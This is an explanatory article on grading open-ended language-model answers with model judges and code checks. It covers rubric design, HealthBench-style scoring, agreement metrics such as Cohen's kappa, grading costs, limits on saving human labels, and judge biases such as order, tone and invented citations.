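# Model Judges and Deterministic Checks in the Grading of Open-Ended Answers

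## How does a model grade an open-ended answer?

People who build and use large language models, which are computer programs that write text in reply to a prompt, need to know how good the replies are. When a question has one correct answer, such as a year or the letter of a multiple-choice option, a few lines of code can compare the reply with an answer key. Much of what people ask of language models has no answer key because it calls for open-ended answers, such as essays, replies to customers or research reports, which can be good in many different wordings.

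Since 2023, it has become common for one language model to grade another's open-ended answers. The grading model is called a model judge or "LLM-as-a-judge". It often uses a rubric, a written list of criteria that usually carry points, and returns one verdict on each criterion.

### Why answer keys and human graders fall short

Matching against an answer key can fail even when the answer is a number. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the key held "96.124991…". After the test was repaired and the model was given a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

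Researchers long graded prose with ROUGE and BLEU, formulas that count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. They mark down a sound answer that uses different words and reward an answer that copies the reference. *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal writing (Nagl, 2026), reports that ROUGE scores for legal summaries had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.21 with experts' scores, where 1 would be perfect.

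People can read prose, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Nagl describes a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts. The graders had a sample solution but no point scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points. Researchers measure model judges against human graders' verdicts, called human labels, so such disagreements affect the evaluation of model judges too.

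### Three kinds of grader

Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people. Code-based graders compare strings, run test programs or look up the final state of a database, for instance to see whether a refund went through. They are fast, cheap and objective, and engineers can easily trace a failure to its cause. They are also brittle, because they reject valid variations that their author did not foresee, and they are of limited use for more subjective tasks. These checks are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gets the same verdict, but that verdict can still be wrong, as it was with the grader that rejected "96.12".

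Model-based graders are flexible, work at scale and can handle free-form text and nuance. But their verdicts can change from one run to the next, they cost more than code, and people have to calibrate them against human graders before trusting their accuracy. Human graders are the standard for both model-based graders and code, but Anthropic says they are expensive and slow, and that they often require many experts.

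The guide recommends deterministic graders where possible, model graders where necessary, and people for additional validation. One task can have several graders. An evaluator may require a pass from every grader, set a threshold for their total score, or combine the two methods.

### Where model judging came from

Model judging took its present form when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could stand in for human voters. People clearly preferred some chatbots to others, but the standard benchmarks, which used short, checkable answers, barely distinguished them. So the team wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and roleplay. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence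 starts with the letter A.

Six models answered the questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs, with the people casting about 3,000 votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Random choice would produce 50% agreement. With ties included, the figures for the first part of each question drop to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice.

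The result made the method popular, but it is narrower than its reputation suggests, since it covers only preferences between chatbots, some of which were far better than others. Agreement between GPT-4 and the voters rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models of very different quality. Zheng and colleagues also found that the judge was biased, for example towards the answer it received first.

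### Comparing, scoring and checking criteria

Judges grade in three main formats, which *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In direct assessment, it receives one answer and gives it a single overall score. In rubric-based evaluation, it decides whether the answer meets each criterion separately. The prompt in any of the three formats can include a reference solution, which helps most when the judge cannot reliably solve the problem itself. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics question in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

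Comparing two answers is the easiest judgment to make, but the number of comparisons grows quickly as models are added. Ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and a careful evaluator runs each pair twice with the order swapped. The results rank the models but don't establish whether the winning answer was good enough to send.

A direct score needs only one model call per answer, but the number has no fixed meaning. Scores can shift when the evaluator changes the judge, and they bunch together. In *Autorubric*, a paper describing their open-source grading software, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) cite earlier findings that a model scoring from 1 to 5 may give a 3 to most of what it grades.

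Rubrics define what a score means in advance and leave a record of what the answer lacked. They also seem to bring judges closer to expert graders, at least in law. In a study that Nagl reviews, GPT-5 graded four final exams at US law schools, and its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when the prompt contained the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it did not. The best evidence for comparing answers in pairs instead comes from the same survey. Practising attorneys graded answers that researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for the attorneys' pairwise choices and 0.15 for their rubric scores. The gap was smaller for a GPT-5.4 judge, at 0.38 and 0.20. Those quality levels were artificial, since one prompt made every aspect of an answer better or worse together, whereas real answers differ in what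 they cover. Still, anyone who only wants to know which of two answers is better has good reason to ask for a comparison. A rubric is the better choice when the answer has to meet a standard and someone needs to know where it fell short.

### Rubric grading step by step

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers who ask for refunds. Every reply must include the ticket number, stay under 150 words and offer at most $100, and code can check all three. Four other criteria require understanding the reply, so the company uses a model judge for them.

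| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States what the company will do about the refund, and by when | +5 |
| Explains which rule of the refund policy applies | +3 |
| Acknowledges the customer's frustration | +2 |
| Suggests that the customer is to blame | −4 |

The model writes this reply: "I'm sorry, I know this has been frustrating. On ticket 48213, we will return $80 to your card within five working days. Next time, please check the size chart before you order."

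Most of the work is in writing the criteria, before any model runs. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, says each criterion should be clear, test exactly one thing, be measurable, and not depend on the other criteria. A criterion such as "is polite and explains the refund" tests two things, so a judge has no good verdict for a reply that does only one of them. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, adds that each criterion should be a complete sentence that makes sense on its own. The people who write its criteria give each one up to 10 points by importance, deduct up to 10 for misleading or undesirable content, and try out the wording on several AI-written answers.

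Criteria can also have graded levels, such as a scale from 1 to 5, but judges match the exact level less often than they match a yes-or-no label. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, a Gemini 3 Flash judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion about factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with ordered levels. On those four, it was usually within one level of the reference. Rao and Callison-Burch, who ran the test, caution against generalizing from it because it included only one yes-or-no criterion. Coarse labels also raise agreement partly because they record fewer distinctions between answers.

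A simple test can expose bad criteria before grading starts. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical evidence summaries, sends the judge every criterion with an empty answer. The judge must mark each one "not met", because a criterion that an empty answer can satisfy measures something other than the answer.

The prompt to the judge contains the conversation, the answer, the criterion and instructions on how to decide. The instructions are needed because the wording of a criterion can be ambiguous. For example, the judge prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) requires an answer to meet every part of a criterion, but not to contain every example introduced by "such as" or "including". It also covers criteria that carry negative points, which are easy to grade backwards. For the −4 criterion in the refund rubric, "met" means that the reply blames the customer,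 so a good reply should be marked "not met".

The prompt can leave out the points. Pombal and colleagues note that the judge in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, has no access to them.

Some evaluators give the judge a few graded examples. Rao and Callison-Burch raised a Gemini 3 Flash judge's accuracy on chemistry exam answers from 78.0% to 80.7% by including five examples. Of 819 verdicts, 54 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong.

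The judge can grade the refund rubric's four criteria in separate requests or all in one. Separate requests are meant to reduce the halo effect, known from research on human graders, in which a good impression on one point influences the grades on the others. However, each request has to include the whole reply.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a later study by the same two researchers (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), tested this on nine sets of answers with human labels. Three inexpensive judges decided 5,003 criteria, both in separate calls and as whole rubrics. Separate calls took 5,003 requests, compared with 1,021 for whole rubrics. The difference in cost was much smaller, because most of the money went on the text the judges wrote. Separate calls cost 1.82 times as much as whole rubrics for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times as much for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times as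 much for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Neither method was consistently more accurate. Of 27 comparisons, one for each judge on each set, 16 had the two methods within five points of each other and 7 were inconclusive. In the other four, the whole rubric was more accurate twice, both times on essays by language learners, and less accurate twice. On this evidence, the halo effect is a weak reason to use separate calls, though an evaluator with an unusual rubric would do well to try both methods.

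For each criterion, the judge returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the judge writes its critique before its verdict so that the verdict can draw on the critique. Explanations help people review the grades, but they are weak evidence of how the judge reached a verdict, because a language model can produce a plausible reason after the fact.

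A third option is useful when the judge lacks the information to decide. Anthropic suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown", and the Autorubric software has a "cannot assess" verdict. The evaluator then has to decide how to score that verdict. If the prompt in the refund case does not include the company's policy, the judge may be unable to assess the +3 criterion. Counting the criterion as unmet keeps the possible total at 10 points, while skipping it lowers the total to 7 and gives the same reply a higher score.

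A program has to read the verdict from the judge's reply, so evaluators ask for a fixed format. This is typically JSON, a notation for structured data, with one field for the explanation and one for true or false. The interface to the model can enforce the format, which removes parsing failures according to *GIM*. *GIM* also retries judge calls up to three times.

Calls still fail occasionally, and the handling of failures affects the grades. In Rao and Callison-Burch's whole-rubric runs, five requests to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, and the researchers left the 24 missing verdicts out of the count. With separate calls, nine requests failed, and the software recorded three of them as "not met". Three in 5,003 is harmless, but if many more requests failed, the same behaviour would lower the scores of good answers, and the verdicts would not show that anything had gone wrong.

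**Adding up.** The judge's work ends with the verdicts. Language models make mistakes in addition, so the sum belongs in code, as Nagl recommends.

### HealthBench's scoring rule

HealthBench has become a common model for that sum. It consists of 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians wrote, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the official rule for a single answer:

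score = (points of all criteria met, negative ones included) ÷ (sum of the positive points available)

The refund reply says what will happen and when (+5) and acknowledges the frustration (+2). It does not explain the policy, so it misses the +3. The remark about the size chart suggests that the customer is to blame, so the reply loses 4 points. The total is 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 out of a possible 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, for a score of 3/10. The reply would have scored 7/10 without its last sentence.

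Penalties count only in the numerator, so a score can fall below zero. A reply that does nothing but blame the customer gets −4/10. Under the official rule, the evaluator averages the scores of all answers, including negative ones, and then clips the average, setting it to 0 if it is negative and to 1 if it exceeds 1. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, follows the same order.

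Others, including the Autorubric software and *EvidenceAgentBench*, clip each answer's score before averaging, although *EvidenceAgentBench* presents its formula as HealthBench's. If a perfect reply scores 1.0 and one that only blames the customer scores −0.4, averaging first gives 0.3. Clipping first turns the −0.4 into 0 and gives an average of 0.5.

The two methods could give considerably different results on a hard test with many negative scores. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report a score of 0.68 for their company's medical assistant on the 1,000 hardest conversations, against 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Their published procedure clips each answer's score, while the GPT-5 figure comes from OpenAI. If OpenAI used the official rule, some of that lead may come from the difference in method.

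Changing the judge can also change scores. HealthBench's original judge is GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that with Gemma-4-31B as the judge instead, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 6.4 points below its published score on one part of the benchmark. MeditronFO's developers now compare models only under the same judge.

### How to tell whether a judge is any good

A judge makes a false pass when it accepts a bad answer or an unmet criterion, and a false fail when it rejects a good answer or a met criterion. In the refund case, a false pass on the whole reply means a customer gets a bad message, and a false fail means a good one is held back.

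Grading errors have the opposite effect on the score when a criterion carries negative points. If the judge misses the remark about the size chart, it wrongly marks the criterion as unmet, and this false fail raises the reply's score from 3/10 to 7/10.

The simplest measure of a judge's quality is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. Raw agreement can be badly misleading when most answers are good. Suppose people have labelled 100 refund replies, 90 as acceptable and 10 as unacceptable. Judge A accepts every reply, while Judge B makes errors of both kinds but catches nearly all the bad replies.

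| | Good replies accepted (of 90) | Bad replies rejected (of 10) | False passes | False fails | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0.00 |
| Judge B | 81 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 90% | 0.59 |

Judge A is useless, since the company could replace it with the word "yes", and yet its raw agreement equals that of Judge B. Cohen's kappa, the figure in the last column, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement pₒ with pₑ, the agreement to expect from two graders who hand out their verdicts at the same overall rates but without looking at the answers:

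κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. People accept 90% of the replies and Judge A accepts 100%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. Observed agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is 0. Judge B accepts 82%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756. Its observed agreement is 0.90 too, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.756) ÷ (1 − 0.756), or 0.59.

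Published results look less impressive after this correction. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that a judge with "85% agreement" has a kappa of about 0.48. Chance explains only part of that drop, because the 85% excludes ties and the kappa apparently includes them. The 2023 figures for GPT-4 allow a rough check. Without ties, agreement was 85%, and correcting for the 50% expected from random choice gives 0.70. With ties, agreement was 66%, and correcting for the expected 33% gives 0.49. So a good part of the fall from 85% to 0.48 probably comes from including ties, where judges and people find it hardest to agree.

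Kappa is also flawed because it depends on how common bad answers are. A judge that accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are bad, 0.59 when 10% are, and 0.14 when 1% are. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason. Its validation sets are lopsided by design, and raw agreement on one set of 50 items was 98%.

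It is therefore safer to report both the share of bad answers that the judge rejects and the share of good answers that it accepts. Neither rate depends on the mix of good and bad answers. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing between judges by the average of the two rates. In their example from safety testing, raw agreement favors the worse judge. Of 1,000 responses, 83 broke the rules. One judge agreed with the labels on 85% of responses and missed 20 violations. The other agreed on 90% but missed 36.

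The judge with the lower agreement is also better at comparing models. It flags 76% of the responses that break the rules and wrongly flags 15% of those that do not. The difference between these rates is 61 points, so the gap it measures between two models is, on average, 61% of the real gap. If one model breaks the rules 20 percentage points more often than another, the measured gap will average about 12 points with this judge and about 10 with the judge that has 90% agreement.

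## What does a model judge save, and what does it still cost?

Model judges make mistakes, but their verdicts cost a tiny fraction of what an expert's do. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked five language models from 2026 to compare two short answers to the same question, briefly explain the choice and name the better answer. At October 2026 prices, a thousand such verdicts cost from $0.31 with Claude Haiku 5.5 to $7.28 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

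They also tested eight decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. These cost $0.02 to $0.20 per 1,000 verdicts. At the median, a model judge cost 37 times as much as a decision model and took six times as long, mostly because it wrote an explanation.

| Grader | Price of 1,000 verdicts | What one verdict involves |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | about $1,670 | Deciding one of ten criteria, at ten minutes per answer and $100 an hour |
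| Model judge of 2026 | $0.31 to $7.28 | Comparing two short answers, with a brief explanation |
| Decision model | $0.02 to $0.20 | Making the same comparison, with no explanation |
| Code | close to zero | Counting words or finding a ticket number |

The expert's reading time and hourly rate are assumptions. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses a higher illustrative figure of $5 per human judgment. Simple code costs almost nothing to run, though a programmer has to write and maintain it.

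Paying more does not reliably buy a better judge. On a varied set of user questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each picked the preferred answer 80% of the time, but Gemini cost less, at $1.48 per 1,000 verdicts. The decision models picked it 65% to 78% of the time. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* found much the same with older models. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $1 per 1,000 verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about $15. All of these judges cost less than GPT-4 did in 2023, when *JudgeLM* reported spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgments, or $40 per 1,000.

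### The bill for a test of 500 answers

Suppose an evaluator has 500 answers with ten criteria each, and runs the judge three times because its verdicts can vary. That makes 500 × 10 × 3 = 15,000 verdicts. At the prices above, these would cost $5 to $109 with a model judge, or $0.30 to $3 with a decision model. An expert who takes ten minutes per answer needs 83 hours to grade the set once, which costs about $8,300, or $25,000 for three experts.

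The judge's total is a rough estimate, because the prices come from comparing two answers and the example needs verdicts on single criteria. It seems to be in the right range. For Rao and Callison-Burch's 5,003 rubric verdicts, the decision model Jev cost $0.063, and three inexpensive model judges cost 29 to 325 times as much, or about $0.37 to $4.10 per 1,000 verdicts.

Human grading has drawbacks besides its price. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decision tasks with human graders, points out that someone has to plan and coordinate the experts' work, and that another panel would produce different numbers. Once the original experts are no longer available, adding a newer model means repeating the whole study. A model judge takes three to six seconds per verdict and can handle many requests at once, so an evaluator can grade a new model on the day it comes out.

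### What drives the bill

Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, for both the text a model reads and the text it writes. When the answers being graded are short, most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, the explanations were 90 to 540 tokens long. Some models also reason at length before answering, and the evaluator pays for those tokens too.

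When a model judge grades long work, reading becomes the main expense. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, then used a model judge to grade the code and results. The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper. The judge grades each criterion in a separate call that includes the paper and the most relevant files.

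To grade one submission, the judge therefore reads about 50 million tokens, or 120,000 per criterion, and writes about 2 million. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, this cost $66 in 2025, or about 16 cents per verdict. That is more than 20 times the price of the most expensive verdict in Lukassen and colleagues' test.

Starace and colleagues compared several judges' grades with human labels. They report F1, which is high only if most of the judge's passes are right and the judge passes most of the criteria that deserve it. A perfect judge scores 1.

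| Grader (2025) | Cost per submission | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |
| Human expert | $1,200 | used as the reference |

The human figure of $1,200 per submission assumes 12 hours of work at a hypothetical $100 an hour. It may be too low, because the team says that expert grading took tens of hours per paper in preliminary experiments. Grading all 646 of the project's runs would cost about $775,000 with experts and still about $43,000 with o3-mini, at $66 per submission. Even the price of short judgments can matter in a big experiment. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what a judge needs to see, stopped using Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge because of its cost.

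The number of calls affects cost most when the material is long. Grading each criterion in a separate call less than doubled the cost on Rao and Callison-Burch's short answers. With a long report, each call has to include the whole report again, so the cost can grow almost in proportion to the number of criteria unless the provider discounts repeated text.

Starace and colleagues merged detailed criteria into broader ones, which cut the cost of grading one submission to a tenth. The overall score stayed close to that of the full rubric, but they call the result preliminary and saw unsatisfactory grades in other cases. They also offer a version of the benchmark that grades only whether the submitted code looks correct, without running it. Grading then costs $10, but it measures something different, and the o1 agent's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

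Judging a pair of answers in both orders doubles the cost, and running the judge three times triples it. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, the 2026 model judges repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts when given the same user questions and answers a second time, so extra runs can catch some unstable verdicts. Six of the eight decision models repeated more than 99.7% of theirs, so an evaluator would learn almost nothing by running them again. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* proposes repeating the judgment more often for answers whose scores vary most, rather than equally often for every answer.

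Grading agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, requires more calls to the judge and more reading per call. Anthropic recommends several attempts at each task because agents' behaviour varies between runs. A judge that grades how the agent worked may have to read the full transcript of each attempt, including the agent's messages, reasoning, calls to other software and intermediate results. If code rejects an answer first, the judge doesn't need to be called.

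Grading with code can also take a lot of computing if the code has to run the submitted work. Starace and colleagues run each submission on a fresh machine with a graphics processor and allow it up to 12 hours, although submissions by AI agents took only 5.5 minutes on average.

### What the price list leaves out

Someone has to write the rubric first. Each PaperBench rubric took many tens of hours over several weeks, with help from one of the paper's original authors. At $100 an hour, 40 hours of that work would cost $4,000, about 60 times the cost of grading one submission with o3-mini. The expense makes sense if the evaluator uses the rubric many times, and human graders would need a rubric too.

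Measuring how often the judge is wrong still requires human labels. In the example of 500 answers, having an expert grade 100 of them costs about $1,670, at least 15 times the total cost of the judge. Buying too few labels often costs more in the end. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for dividing a budget between cheap scores and expensive reference labels. Under this rule, the share of the budget spent on labels should equal the share of the uncertainty that comes from calibrating the judge.

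In one of its experiments, with 50 reference labels for 1,000 prompts, calibration caused about 90% of the uncertainty. The rule implies that more of the budget should have gone to labels. The setup still ranked the systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The reference labels came from a stronger model, GPT-5, so the experiment does not show how well the setup would match human judgments.

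A new judge can shift the scores, so it needs the same testing as the old one. An evaluator who keeps the old answers and their human labels can test the new judge on them for little more than the cost of running it.

Changing the evaluated model costs more because it requires new labels. A judge may be too generous to one model and too harsh on another, and only labels on the new model's answers can reveal that. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how well judges trained on one generation of models work on another.

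The most serious risk of using a model judge may be a bad decision, such as choosing the worse of two models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that high agreement with the correct verdicts gives little protection against this. If a judge agrees with them 85% of the time, its average score for a model can be up to 15 points too high or too low, so in the worst case it would rank two models almost 30 points apart in the wrong order. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing the right order would take agreement above 99%.

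A case that bad is rare with real judges, but the problem does occur in practice. Dorner and colleagues took the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and graded them against Llama-3 70B's answers instead of the answer key. The ranking changed substantially, even though Llama-3 70B gets 79% of the questions right.

### How many expert verdicts can a judge replace?

More verdicts from the same judge reduce random error but not bias. In the refund example, people accept 90% of the replies and Judge B accepts 82%. A million more verdicts from Judge B would give a very precise estimate that is still 8 points too low. An estimate from a random sample of 15 replies graded by people would have a typical error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 15), or 7.7 points. Those 15 human verdicts are therefore slightly more useful for estimating the share of good replies than any number of verdicts from Judge B,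 unless the evaluator uses human labels to correct the judge.

Lowering the judge's price does not help much. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget between a cheap grader and an expensive one. With their method, the cheap grader is worth using only if

E < V × cₕ ÷ (cₕ + c_g)

For yes-or-no verdicts, E is the share on which the judge and the expert disagree, and V is the variance of the expert's verdicts. The prices of one expert verdict and one judge verdict are cₕ and c_g. At $1.67 and $0.007, the price term is 0.996, so the condition would be almost the same if the judge were free. When 90% of the replies are good, V is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Judge B disagrees with people on 10% of them, so E is 0.10. Because E is larger than V, the evaluator should spend the whole budget on people.

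That method takes the judge's verdicts at full weight before correcting them. An evaluator who gives them less weight can still get some use out of Judge B, but Dorner and colleagues prove that the gain has a ceiling. With randomly sampled human labels and a correction that is right on average, a judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

τ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For Judge B, ρ² is 0.39 and τ is 1.64. A hundred human labels combined with unlimited verdicts from Judge B are therefore worth at most 164 human labels. Judge A, which accepts everything, adds nothing.

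Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. If the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives good answers, ρ² is at most 0.5 and τ is at most 2. Such a judge can save at most half of the human labels, however little it costs to run. This is because it makes at least as many errors as the model it grades, so measuring its errors takes nearly as much human work as measuring the model's.

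Judge B falls under the theorem because both figures are 90%. Suppose it graded a weaker model, only half of whose replies were good, and still judged 90% of both the good and the bad ones correctly. Its ρ² would rise to 0.64, and 100 labels could give the same precision as 278 without the judge. A judge therefore saves the most labels on weak models and the fewest on the newest and strongest, which are often the ones people most want to evaluate.

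The savings in experiments were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found a τ above 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, τ came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little but did not raise τ above 2 for the strongest models.

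Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, got worse results with newer models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the judge saved human labels in only six of the 56 pairings of a judge and an evaluated model. The largest reduction in labels needed was 31%, with GPT-5.5 judging the small Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would take four times as many human labels as grading a random sample by hand. No pairing saved labels on MMMU-Pro, a test with images.

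With the price of the judge's verdicts included, the six useful pairings saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

That result is poor partly because Choi and colleagues use the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. The best correction in Dorner and colleagues' analysis also uses the labels as direct evidence about the model being graded, so in theory it never does worse than using the labels alone.

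The limit of one half also has exceptions. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model can raise τ to as much as 4, and one that makes a tenth as many can raise it to 20. A judge is most likely to have such an advantage when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A good rubric or a reference solution can make checking easier, so rubric grading may save more labels than these multiple-choice experiments suggest, though none of them tested this.

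## Which irrelevant features of an answer change a judge's verdict?

A model judge can give a wrong verdict because it misunderstands an answer, lacks the knowledge to grade it, or responds to something irrelevant to quality, such as the answer's place in the prompt. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" only for responses to irrelevant features and "error" for failures of knowledge or reasoning. The distinction matters when an evaluator compares models, because collecting more verdicts does not remove a bias. For example, a judge that favors bullet points will tend to prefer whichever refund assistant uses more of them.

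### Testing for a bias

A bias test changes one feature that should not matter and counts how often the verdict changes. Some verdicts would change anyway, because judges do not always repeat themselves. Lukassen and colleagues correct for this by also sending each original prompt twice. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same on the repeat, and the robustness rate is the share that stay the same after the change:

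excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of refund replies. When it receives the same prompts again, 10 verdicts change, so the consistency rate is 0.90. When an evaluator adds an invented citation to one reply in each pair, 26 verdicts change, so the robustness rate is 0.74. Adding the citation changes 16 more verdicts than repeating the prompts does, an excess of 0.16. Without the repeat, the evaluator would attribute all 26 changes to the citation.

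The excess can understate a bias but not overstate it, as long as chance changes verdicts equally often in both runs. If the citation in this example really changed 20 verdicts, chance would have turned 2 of those back and changed 8 of the other 80, for a total of 18 + 8 = 26 changes.

Lukassen and colleagues tested nine of the twelve biases in CALM, a 2025 benchmark. Their judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from 2024, five language models from 2026 and eight decision models. Each judge received 13,251 altered prompts and 972 original prompts twice each. Each question in one set had two correct answers, one less clear and coherent than the other. Each question in the other set had one answer labeled as preferred in the source dataset and one labeled as rejected. Every prompt told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

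The effect of an irrelevant feature depends on which answer has it. A judge's bias against citations causes errors only when the better answer has one. If a test adds citations only to worse answers, the same judge looks robust or even more accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the better answer 59% of the time without citations, 94% with a citation on the worse answer and 27% with one on the better answer. The team therefore added citations and padding to each answer in turn.

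The table gives the excess as verdicts per 100.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 | Eight decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
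| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |

Judges have not become less biased overall since GPT-4o. Averaged over the study's twelve tests, the excess was 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median judge of 2026. The 2026 judges mostly ignore order and popularity, but tone and citations affect them at least as much as they affected older judges.

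Some features had little effect on any judge. A note giving one assistant an identity, such as female or refugee, changed no more verdicts than a note that it was a software engineer. This is weak evidence of fairness, because identity rarely appears in real texts as a one-line label.

### A second benchmark

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench from pairs of answers that people had ranked. For seven of its twelve biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers so that the worse one had the irrelevant feature and the better one did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the new pairs, and the team kept only the pairs where its verdict still matched the human ranking. The benchmark measures how many of a judge's correct verdicts become wrong after the change.

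| Judge | Length | Formatting | Order | Claimed majority | All twelve biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 43.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 21.7% | 22.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 19.5% | 10.2% |

These percentages include changes that would have occurred if the judge had graded the same unaltered pairs again, so they probably exaggerate the bias of the stronger judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 of 4,504 pairs, but from wrong to right on 291. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is clear evidence that the irrelevant features pulled it towards the worse answer.

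High accuracy on ordinary answers does not guarantee robustness. Two of the tested reward models, which score answers mainly for use in training, each judged about 83% of the unaltered pairs correctly. After the changes, one lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23%.

### The order of the answers

Both judges from 2024 favoured the answer they received first, despite instructions in the prompt to ignore the order. This bias has almost disappeared from the newer language models in Lukassen and colleagues' study but remains in all eight decision models. JudgeBiasBench also found a lot of it in the small Qwen3-8B.

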